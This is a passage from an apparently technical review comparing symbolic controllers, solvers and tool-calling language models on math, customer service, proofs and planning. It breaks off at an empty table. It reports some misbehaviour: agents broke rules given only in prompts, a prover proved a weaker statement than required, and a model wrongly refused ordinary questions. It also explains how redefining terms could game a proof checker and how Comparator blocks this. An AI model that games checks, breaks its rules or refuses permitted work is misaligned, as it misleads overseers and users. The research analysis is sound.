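The 40-point gap between the router and the tool-calling agent overstates the effect of routing. Word problems account for about 22 of the points. On these, the router let the model reason for up to 512 tokens, while the agent had to respond with a single tool call. When the model is limited to 30 tokens on word problems, the router's lead shrinks to 19 points, most of it from algebra and logic.

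The agent also struggled with more than choosing a solver. It often failed to call the logic engine at all, but in algebra it wrote calls that the solver couldn't parse. With the router, ordinary code extracts the equation from the prompt, so the model neither chooses the solver nor writes its input. Relieving the model of writing the input may matter more, because the small model in Xu and colleagues' experiment also chose solvers well but translated badly.

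Routing was easy on this benchmark because the arithmetic, algebra and logic prompts follow regular patterns. Hand-written rules also sorted all 100 prompts correctly, and the system scored 99.0% when they replaced the learned automata. Prompts from users who embed an equation in a story would be harder to route, and a solver may be able to handle a far smaller share of them than the three quarters in this test. A larger model would presumably also make fewer of the agent's mistakes.

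The most accurate version of the router takes more than two minutes per word problem on the Raspberry Pi and uses almost twice as much energy per prompt as the tool-calling agent. The 30-token version uses less than half as much energy per prompt as the agent.

### Bellman language models

A router makes one choice per prompt, but a customer service agent has to choose at every turn. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) compute many of these choices in advance. They call the result a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman's equation for the best move in each state. The controller runs outside the language model and leaves it unchanged.

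Their main test is the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer might be unable to send picture messages. The method has four steps:

1. Simple rules turn past conversations into sequences of states. A state records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix, and which check comes next.
2. A program counts how often each fault occurs and how many customer turns each check takes.
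3. A standard algorithm finds the move with the lowest expected cost in each state.
4. During a new conversation, the controller works out the current state from each message. If the state settles what to send, the controller sends it without calling the model. Otherwise the model writes the turn.

In a simplified example, three faults are possible, and each check both finds and fixes one of them:

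| Check | Probability of the fault | Customer turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming is off while the customer is abroad | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Phone is in airplane mode | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Network is set to 2G only | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |

The controller makes the checks in order of probability per turn. Over eight past cases, this order takes 21 customer turns, while the other five take 22 to 30.

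The next table shows results on 114 telecom tasks, with either the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B or Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. In two of the versions, Qwen received the controller's checklist as text but still made every decision.

| System | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the checklist in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with the checklist and every message template in its prompt | 99 | 19.4 |
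| Controller with no model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller with Qwen | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller with Qwen, checks in random order | 97 | 6.5 |
| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| Controller with Opus | 113 | 0.6 |

When Qwen failed, it had usually handed the customer to a human before trying every check. The controller keeps track of every check and blocks up to three premature handoffs per conversation. Computing the order of the checks contributed little, since a random order solved almost as many tasks and the order in the company's troubleshooting guide solved 103. A simple script that follows the guide would probably have provided most of the benefit in telecom.

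Opus had little room to improve, so the controller mainly saved money. In a later test with an improved controller, the cost per conversation fell from $0.49 to about $0.01.

Computing the best move helped more in a simulation of ordering stock under uncertain demand. The controller scored 0.625 without calling the language model, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. A standard ordering rule scored 0.531 when Vatsa and Eiers gave it the same demand forecasts, so better decisions accounted for about half of the controller's gain over that rule.

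The method helps little when most of the work is writing. On bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the state determined what to do in only 15–22% of a coding agent's turns. The controller succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, as did a simple rule that stops the agent at its first passing test. The agent alone succeeded in 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Turning a model's reasoning into a solver

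A controller can also try a symbolic solver first and call the language model only if the solver fails. *REACOMP* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build that solver. The solver has to find a sequence of text replacements that turns each example input into its output. The hard version of the benchmark needs up to 20 replacements in the right order.

A language model first attempts about 100 of the tasks and writes out its reasoning. A coding agent reads these records, looks for strategies that worked and mistakes that recur, and writes an ordinary Python program that searches for solutions. For each new task, the harness runs this program and checks its answer against the examples. It calls the language model only if the answer fails this check.

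| System, on 1,216 hard tasks | Solved | Tokens used (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, up to 32 tries per task | 68.4% | 332.1 | $57.83 |
| One generated solver | 74.7% | 0 | $0.85 |
| Seven generated solvers together | 84.7% | 0 | $7.11 |
| Seven solvers, then the language model | 85.8% | 71.6 | $19.89 |

The costs include building the solvers. A coding agent that tackled each task separately solved only 24.9% of them and cost about $224, so writing one general program worked far better.

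Once the seven solvers had run, the language model added only about one percentage point. On an easier version of the benchmark, the model alone scored 93.8%, slightly better than the seven solvers' 91.3%.

ReaComp suits these tasks because the harness can check every answer exactly. The graph-coloring controller had no such check for "not solvable".

### Unforeseen cases, misread states and upkeep

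People who write a workflow can't foresee every case, so the controller needs a fallback when no rule applies. ReaComp and the Bellman controller call the language model. In telecom, unfamiliar states rarely made this necessary. The 1,721 training conversations contained only 69 different decision states, and just 2 of 965 test conversations reached a state outside that set.

Vatsa and Eiers also tested 60 tasks, each with a type of fault missing from the training data. Qwen solved 22 alone and 42 with the controller. The controller could handle these faults because the troubleshooting guide lists a check for each of them. It tried these checks last, and it could not have added a check that the guide leaves out. The simulated customers may also vary less than real ones.

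The controller calls the model only when it detects that it has no rule for a situation. If it misreads a message, it may enter the wrong state, one it has a rule for, and act without calling the model. On 95.7% of turns in the training conversations, the rules correctly determined whether the customer's problem was fixed. Once the decisions had been worked out, most remaining failures came from misreading the conversation or carrying out a step badly.

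A symbolic controller can still decide wrongly if a language model supplies the state it relies on. In *AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a controller outside the main model decides whether an agent should keep calling tools, write its answer or stop. It treats a task as complete if a language model has recorded that the answer is complete and that no further tool is needed, so a wrong judgment by that model can end the run too early.

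Symbolic controllers also take work to build and maintain. The tree for section 130(1) took a legal researcher about three hours to draft and another four or five to refine on about 50 posts, and it covers only that subsection. If a court changes the meaning of "public peace", an expert can update the notes for that one question, but someone has to notice the ruling first.

A coding agent wrote the Bellman controllers, which take 300 to 1,250 lines of code for each kind of work. Vatsa and Eiers built three versions for telecom. Each time, they repaired whatever had gone wrong most often. Out of 114 tasks, the first version failed 20, the second 12 and the third 5. With Opus, the controller saves about $0.48 per conversation, so one that costs $1,000 to build pays for itself after about 2,100 conversations. If only the costs of the moves change, a program can recompute the decisions without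 new data. A new tool or procedure needs new code, and if the mix of customers' problems shifts, the developers have to check whether the old states still cover it.

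## The language model decides when to use symbolic tools

A language model can also run the whole task itself and call a solver, calculator or compiler only when it chooses to. In the third refund design, the model could consult the airline's rule engine but didn't have to. Nobody has to write a workflow in advance, so the system can attempt requests that no workflow covers. But the model can skip the tool, give it the wrong problem or disregard its answer.

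### ReAct and the tool loop

The loop goes back to ReAct, short for "reason and act", a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2023. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, describes it as a cycle of thoughts, actions and observations. In outline, the harness runs this program:

```
history = the task
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
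    result = run(tool call)
    add reply and result to history
```

On each turn, the model reads the history and writes either a tool call or an answer. The harness runs any tool call and adds the result to the history. It treats a reply with no tool call as the final answer. Harnesses usually also limit the number of steps or the cost.

### Constraint solvers as tools

*MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) connects this loop to constraint solvers. It is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. When the server starts, a person selects one of three solvers: MiniZinc for constraint problems, PySAT for true-or-false formulas, or Z3. The model then has tools to add, replace or delete one item of the formal problem, such as a variable or a constraint, and to clear, display or solve the whole problem.

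For the round trip through Austria's capitals, the model would build the formal problem one item at a time. After every edit, a program checks the problem for faults such as syntax errors. If the check fails, the server rejects the edit and returns the reason. The model calls the solver when it considers the problem complete.

The model can also revise a formula that runs but has the wrong meaning, which Logic-LM's repair step can't do. Szeider prompts the model to check each solution against the original problem, and reports that the model often detects wrong solutions and corrects the constraints.

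A test version adds a second language model as a reviewer. If the solver finds a solution, the reviewer checks it against every constraint in the original text. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the reviewer checks that every constraint in the formal problem also appears in the text. It doesn't need to look for missing constraints, because a problem that is impossible under some of its constraints is still impossible under all of them. The reviewer can make mistakes, and it doesn't check whether a solution is the best one. By default, the run ends after the review even if the verdict is "incorrect". Szeider tried the system on example problems but did not benchmark it.

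*CP-Agent* (2025) replaces the special editing tools with a general Python session and puts advice about constraint solving in the prompt. This gives the model even more freedom in how it states the problem.

### The five decision rights in the loop

The model now holds most of the decision rights:

1. **Stating the formal problem.** The model writes the constraints or the query. People choose which tools are available and what input they accept.
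2. **Proposing.** A solver may find the solution, but the model proposes the answer that the user receives, and it can do so without calling a solver.
3. **Picking the next step.** The model chooses each tool call, and the harness carries it out.
4. **Accepting.** The model decides whether to believe the tool's result, unless the harness adds a gate on actions or a verifier such as the Lean kernel.
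5. **Stopping.** The model stops by writing a reply without a tool call, although a budget may end the run sooner.

Some harnesses limit the model's control over when to stop. The blog post *The Coming Loop* describes a second loop around the first, which can send another message or start a new session when the model would otherwise have finished.

As a result, the solver's guarantee often doesn't cover the final answer. If the solver proves that a route is optimal, that proof applies to the model's answer only if the model stated the right problem and reported the solver's result. Researchers have measured how often models fail to report the result.

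### Correct results that the model ignores

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models that can write and run Python while they reason about mathematics. One question asks for the smallest distance *a* between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and wants the value of *a*². With *u* = *x*², the squared distance is

```
u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81
```

The minimum is at *u* = 16, where the squared distance is 17. The model's program returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

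Xu and colleagues used a language model to check more than 32,000 recorded solutions for conflicts like this between a model's reasoning and its tool's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained one. In more than half of the conflicts, the model that wrote the solution followed its own reasoning. Cases where the tool's result was correct and the model did not use it made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets.

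The prompts may explain some of this. Two of the models Xu and colleagues tested, both called SimpleTIR, receive a prompt that includes the line "you can choose to believe or not believe it" about the tool's result. A model shouldn't always believe the result, though, because code can run correctly and still solve the wrong problem.

Their remedy, ATTC, estimates from the code whether the result deserves trust. For each token in the code, it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that position. The confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

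```
confidence = (p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(1/n)
```

If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and a tenth has 0.5, the score is about 0.92. This is below the threshold of 0.96, so the harness would insert a sentence instructing the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. Above the threshold, the harness instructs the model to believe the result.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of eight open models by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. All eight models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may ignore their tools less often. The score is another learned estimate, and a model can be confident about code that computes the wrong thing.

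### The cost of offering a tool

A tool can lower accuracy even if it works perfectly. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, most of them with distracting sentences added. Each model either reasoned in words or had a calculator it could call. To help locate the loss, the study also tested two intermediate versions, one with the format for tool calls but no tool, and one with a dummy calculator that returns nothing useful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

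| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-call format, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Dummy calculator | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

All three models did worse with the working calculator than with no tools. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the tool-calling procedure, because the largest drop comes between the second and third rows. But the procedure probably causes only part of that drop, since useless results from a calculator can also mislead a model. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the first and last rows.

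The distracting sentences are not the main cause of the gap either, although the paper attributes it to such noise. On the original problems, which lack those sentences, GPT-4.1 mini scored 93.2% when reasoning in words and 75.4% with the calculator, a larger gap than the overall one.

A calculator also adds little here. Without any tool, GPT-4.1 mini could solve 95% of the problems that it solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy one. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages, the full set of tools lowered the three models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

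In another version, the calculator ignored its input and returned the correct final answer. GPT-4.1 mini still got only 82% of the problems right. Most of the two Qwen models' remaining errors were failures to report the answer the tool had returned.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to help decide when the model should stop. When the model tries to give its final answer, the classifier predicts whether more work would help, and if so, the harness requires another tool step. On new problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a reflection step after each calculation raised it to 74.9%. The best version closed 76% of the gap for Qwen3-4B, 23% for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1 mini, but all three models would still have done better without the calculator.

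Having a tool available can make models less accurate, even when they don't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions in ten subjects. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but 63.5% when they had a tool from the same subject that couldn't answer the question. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer without tools, but when it had a weather lookup tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

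Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of the trials. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could discuss. GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one point, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing.

A short prompt instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer brought the average back to 88%. It raised Llama 3.3 70B from 38.0% to 83.6%. But it made some models less accurate on questions that required the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool on 72% of these questions, down from 94%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

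Most of these models are small or older, and newer ones may manage their tools better. The experiments are still a reason to leave out tools that a task doesn't need and to test each system without them.

### Higher accuracy with thinner reasoning

Even when a tool raises accuracy, the argument behind the answer can get worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. Suppose the task is to find the smallest value of an expression. A program can try many numbers and find a likely minimum, but a full solution must also show that no smaller value exists. The program's output is exact for the numbers it tried, but the model may present it as proof that no other number gives a smaller value.

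With a code interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then compared the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Solutions written with the interpreter left out an average of 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without it. This share rose for all seven models, usually by only a few points.

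GPT-5 judged the solutions and preferred those written without the interpreter for five of the seven models. The two kinds of solution were almost even for o4-mini, while Claude Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter won 58.6% of the comparisons. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, so frequent tool use doesn't always make the reasoning look worse to a judge.

For most models, the gap widened as the number of tool calls rose. Harder problems may lead to both more calls and weaker arguments, so this doesn't show that the calls cause the harm. The models also made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as suspicious and found that 38 used code in place of an argument.

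They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code results only as hints. The judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that the model scored without code. The second was to train the model on pairs of solutions with the same answer, one well argued and one that relied too much on code. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose to 27.6%. The share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, but a separate model that scores individual steps gave lower scores than before.

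The interpreter is useful to someone who needs only the number, but a proof requires more than an answer that happens to be right.

### Is Claude Code a symbolic program?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits the files in a software project and runs commands. After its source code leaked, a dispute arose over what controls it. In April 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the code vindicates hybrid AI. He points to a file called `print.ts`, which has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, inside a "deterministic, symbolic loop". He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

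This combines a claim about who is in control with a claim about why the system works well. The evidence for the first claim is the amount of code. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 512,000 lines and classified only 1.6% as AI decision logic. The other 98.4% handle matters such as permissions, the model's context and recovery from errors. But line counts don't measure how many of the decisions the code makes, because they leave out the language model's weights.

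The loop is a better guide to who decides, and *Dive into Claude Code* describes it as a simple while-loop. The model chooses which file to read, what to change, which test to run and when the work is done. Deterministic code carries out or blocks those choices. It also manages what the model can read, which influences the choices without making them. Claude Code is therefore neural-led, with gates on its actions, because the model holds the right to decide.

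In other coding agents, symbolic code picks the steps. Among the 13 open-source agents Rombaut examined, Agentless follows a fixed sequence that locates a bug and then repairs it, while Moatless Tools uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo does. Seven of the 13 mainly use a ReAct loop. In Aider, the user decides which files the model works on.

Marcus's argument that the tools themselves are symbolic is stronger than his argument from `print.ts`. In a post on X, he counts 53 tools in Claude Code. When a model runs a compiler or a test suite, a program that follows fixed rules does part of the job, and the model can use the result to correct its next step. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Sebastian Raschka similarly argues that the system around a model often matters as much as the model. This could explain why the same model seems more capable in Claude Code than in a plain chat.

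The best evidence for the opposite reading comes from tests that keep the model and change the harness. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures an agent's "time horizon", which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex harness beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of the samples, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

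*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven coding harnesses, gives another example. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and one tool, the command line, yet its reported scores on a standard benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Those scores come from different models, so METR's test is the better evidence. A University of Virginia page on Claude Code concludes that developers should build the environment and not second-guess the model with elaborate decision trees.

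METR's result has limits. Its tasks run without a user, while people mostly use Claude Code interactively. Other harnesses may matter more, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that harnesses designed for a particular benchmark can beat a general one. Most importantly, METR's simple agents can also take actions and see the results, so the comparison doesn't measure what the tools contribute.

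The evidence therefore supports Marcus's claim that tools are valuable more than his claim that the code around them is important. Claude Code is a hybrid system, but its large harness doesn't seem to explain how well the model completes long tasks. Barbaste and colleagues find that large harnesses differ from the minimal one mainly in other ways, such as safety, recovery and cost control.

### The bitter lesson

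The dispute continues an older one over whether to build human knowledge into programs. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly tried this since the 1950s, and that general methods that use more computation for search and learning eventually did better each time. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that Sutton still held this view in 2025 and called adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way such networks learn.

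Critics reply that symbolic parts remain in some of the strongest systems. The chess program Stockfish combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves. Jiayuan Mao, who works on robots, said that a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in images with 99% accuracy, while a hybrid needs a tenth as many. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the debate a distraction and uses whatever makes robots better.

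Sutton's argument applies more to hand-written knowledge than to symbolic search. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and the tree searches in AlphaGo and Stockfish are symbolic programs. Vatsa and Eiers's telecom controller relies more on hand-written knowledge, and its results fit his argument because the controller helped Qwen far more than Opus, the stronger model. HAGeo is a counterexample because a short list of hand-written rules found useful points in geometry problems without a neural network.

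LeCun's objection is that a network trains through many small adjustments, and a rule that is either true or false doesn't show which adjustment would help. The digit-addition system avoids this problem by turning its rule into a formula over probabilities. A model with tools doesn't need such a formula, because it can learn when to call a calculator from whether its final answers are right, and the calculator never has to change.

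All of these claims, including the claim that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, are about capability, meaning how accurate a system is or how much data it needs. Experiments can test them, and the results may change with the next model. Arguments about guarantees don't depend on the model in the same way. A model that issues one forbidden refund in 10,000 conversations is very accurate, but only a gate with the right rule and the right facts can ensure that no forbidden refunds are issued.

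*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares the two ways of imposing rules on coding agents. In eight runs, a harness called CodeScribe limited the number of steps, checked for repeated tool calls and protected certain files. In three other runs, Claude Code had unrestricted access and received its rules only in the prompt. The agents stayed within the rules when the harness enforced them, but not when they were only in the prompt. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a model breaks such rules, and a newer model may well follow them more reliably. However reliably the model follows rules, it cannot change a protected file as long as every edit goes through the harness.

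## Comparisons on the same task: proofs, plans and puzzles

Researchers have tried several arrangements on the same formal proofs, plans and logic puzzles, so these tasks give the best evidence on which component should lead. Proofs allow the cleanest comparison because the same Lean kernel checks every proof, whether a search program or a language model found it, so every arrangement gives the same guarantee. The arrangements differ in how many theorems they prove, how long they take and how much they cost to run.

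### AlphaProof: a search program leads

A Lean proof is a short program. This one proves that if *p* and *q* hold, then *q* and *p* hold:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The line `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, and each of the last two lines proves one of them from the assumption `h`. After every line, Lean lists the remaining goals. A program can therefore search for a proof much as AlphaGo searches for a move, with the remaining goals as the position and the next line as the move.

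In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network suggests lines of a proof and estimates how promising the remaining goals are, while a tree search picks which line to try next. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network on millions of problems that a program had translated into Lean. Mistranslations do little harm here because the network can still practice on the resulting problems.

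To solve the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates millions of variants of each one and learns from them. At the 2024 olympiad it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem overall. Together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 scored enough for a silver medal, but the computation took days, while contestants get nine hours.

### Provers built on general language models

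*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects Claude Code to a set of Lean tools and lets the language model choose the steps. The model can compile a fragment, look up the remaining goals, search Lean's library for a theorem or ask another language model for advice, in any order. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

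Most of the difference came from one tool, which drafts a solution in ordinary mathematical language with one Gemini model and checks it with another. The agent solved four problems without this tool and 11 with it. The last problem, A5, needed a separate subagent that worked on a single lemma. Liu and colleagues budgeted about $50 for most problems but about $1,000 for A5.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler loop called AxProverBase. The model writes a whole proof and Lean compiles it. If the proof fails, the harness returns the errors, and the model updates its notes on what it has tried and writes another proof, up to 50 times. The harness fixes the order of these steps, as in LLM-Modulo, but the model decides how to approach the proof.

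On PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam competition problems, AxProverBase proved 54.7% in one run per problem, using the off-the-shelf model Claude Opus 4.5 inside a short loop. Requena and colleagues list AlphaProof, which uses a specially trained network inside a tree search, at 56%. The scores are close, but the comparison is loose because the two systems had different computing budgets and AxProverBase could search the web, where people have posted solutions to many old Putnam problems. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained to work with Lean, scored 87.9%, but with a budget of ten days on a data-center chip per problem.

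AxProverBase cost $12.60 per problem on average across five benchmarks, including the failures. Hilbert, a more elaborate prover, used roughly a hundred times as many tokens to reach the same score on PutnamBench.

Returning the compiler's errors gave the largest improvement, followed by the notes and then library search. Without feedback, 20 independent attempts per problem produced a correct proof for about 5% of a sample of 100 problems. Stechly and colleagues had found that feedback hardly helped GPT-4 color graphs. A Lean error is probably more useful because it identifies one line in a long proof, so the model can keep the rest.

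The choice of model also mattered. In the same loop, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, partly because Gemini often imported library files that were outdated or didn't exist.

### Proof plans and agent-guided tree search

*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system that takes more control away from the model. The harness keeps a plan, an ordered list of statements that lead to the theorem, and gives each model call one job. A call may revise the plan, write Lean for one statement, or answer a yes/no question. If attempts to prove a statement fail, the harness asks the model whether the statement is true and then whether to split it. In one run, the plan grew from six statements to 32 before everything was proved.

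Three systems with different leaders have published times for the 2025 Putnam. The last column covers the ten problems that all three solved.

| System | Picks the next step | Solved out of 12 | Minutes for all 12 | Minutes for the shared ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Tree search, with informal reasoning in between | 10 | – | 1,175 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Language model | 12 | 3,889 | 1,541 |
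| MerLean-Prover | Harness | 12 | 789 | 501 |

MerLean-Prover was the fastest, but it used Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than Numina's Opus 4.5, and Numina ran everything in sequence. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the speed difference came from the harness.

On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, MerLean-Prover proved ten, one of them after the four-hour limit. The best earlier open-source system, OpenGauss, proved eight, and Claude Code by itself proved four. MerLean-Prover cost an average of $118 per solved theorem. On the four theorems with published costs for both systems, it cost 1.4 to 4.6 times as much as OpenGauss.

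A language model can also steer a tree search. Yao's (2026) MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, covers tasks that require writing a program from a specification and proving in Lean that the program meets it. A plain agent using GPT-5.4, with library search and up to 50 model calls, solved 95.0% of 423 tasks.

Yao then had an agent direct a tree of subagents. Each branch was a partly finished proof in one version and a subagent's entire working history in the other, so in the second version the directing agent could resume a subagent where it had left off. The second version solved a wider range of the medium-difficulty tasks than the plain agent and used fewer tokens. The plain agent did better on the hardest tasks, which needed long, uninterrupted work.

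A simpler test suggests that elaborate agents often add little. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a trial of several agents on OEIS Open, a benchmark of unproved conjectures about number sequences. Neither an agent with subagents and a persistent memory nor one with access to a large library of papers improved on a basic ReAct loop.

### Erdős problem 124 and the intended statement

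The kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the one the mathematician intended. Erdős problem 124 became a well-known example in November 2025, when Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean without human help.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Paul Erdős published two versions, an easier one that allows 1 as a power of each base and a harder one that doesn't.

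Mathematicians discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a forum thread that Nguyễn started. Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement before people got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But the question was the easier version of the problem, with a proof about as hard as a competition problem, and the result seemed to leave the harder version from the original 1996 paper open. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it.

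So the kernel was right to accept the proof, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether Aristotle had solved the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another case, in which an AI system disproved a statement about the "density" of a set under one definition of density and proved it under another. A third reading remains open.

The risk grows if the model can edit the statement. While helping a mathematician formalize a research paper, Numina-Lean-Agent found that some statements were false and corrected them. The mathematician presumably welcomed that, but on a benchmark such corrections would change the question. In one MerLean-Prover run, the model proved a weaker version of an intermediate statement, and the code compiled without errors. A second model call compared the two versions and rejected the proof.

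### How Epoch AI guards the statement

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, uses stricter checks. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. The statements of 50 conjectures come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

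The model works in one isolated container and submits its proof to another. There a program called Comparator compares the submission with the trusted statement and accepts it only if:

1. The theorem is identical to the trusted one.
2. Every definition that the theorem depends on is identical too. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime" so that no number is prime, which would make any claim about all primes true.
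3. The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
4. The whole proof passes the Lean kernel again from scratch.

The model thus fully controls the search but cannot change the statement it has to prove. These checks still depend on the person who approved the trusted statement, because Comparator would accept a proof of the easier version of problem 124 if someone had entered that version.

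Accepting disproofs also matters, since nobody knows in advance which conjectures are true. With $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, one by proof and one by disproof. The other four models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none.

Further attempts with larger budgets raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five, including a disproof of a conjecture from 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. GPT-6 Astra resolved one problem in all six tries, at $47 to $271 per try, but two others in only one of three. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026).

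### Frontier models against classical planners

VAL checks plans as the kernel checks proofs. When Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan, the evidence supported them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and much harder tasks.

The comparison used 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, so the models could not have memorized the solutions. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, including two competition winners, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

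Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a model can no longer use the meaning of words such as "truck" or "load". The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| Planner or model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
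| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart in 2025. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from 20 to 205 to GPT-5's training for reasoning.

Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, and it never recognized the other four. Its score dropped by a net seven tasks in each group. Recognizing the domains therefore can't be the whole explanation for its success. If it were, the score should have dropped mostly in the four it didn't recognize.

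Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow overall lead hides large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
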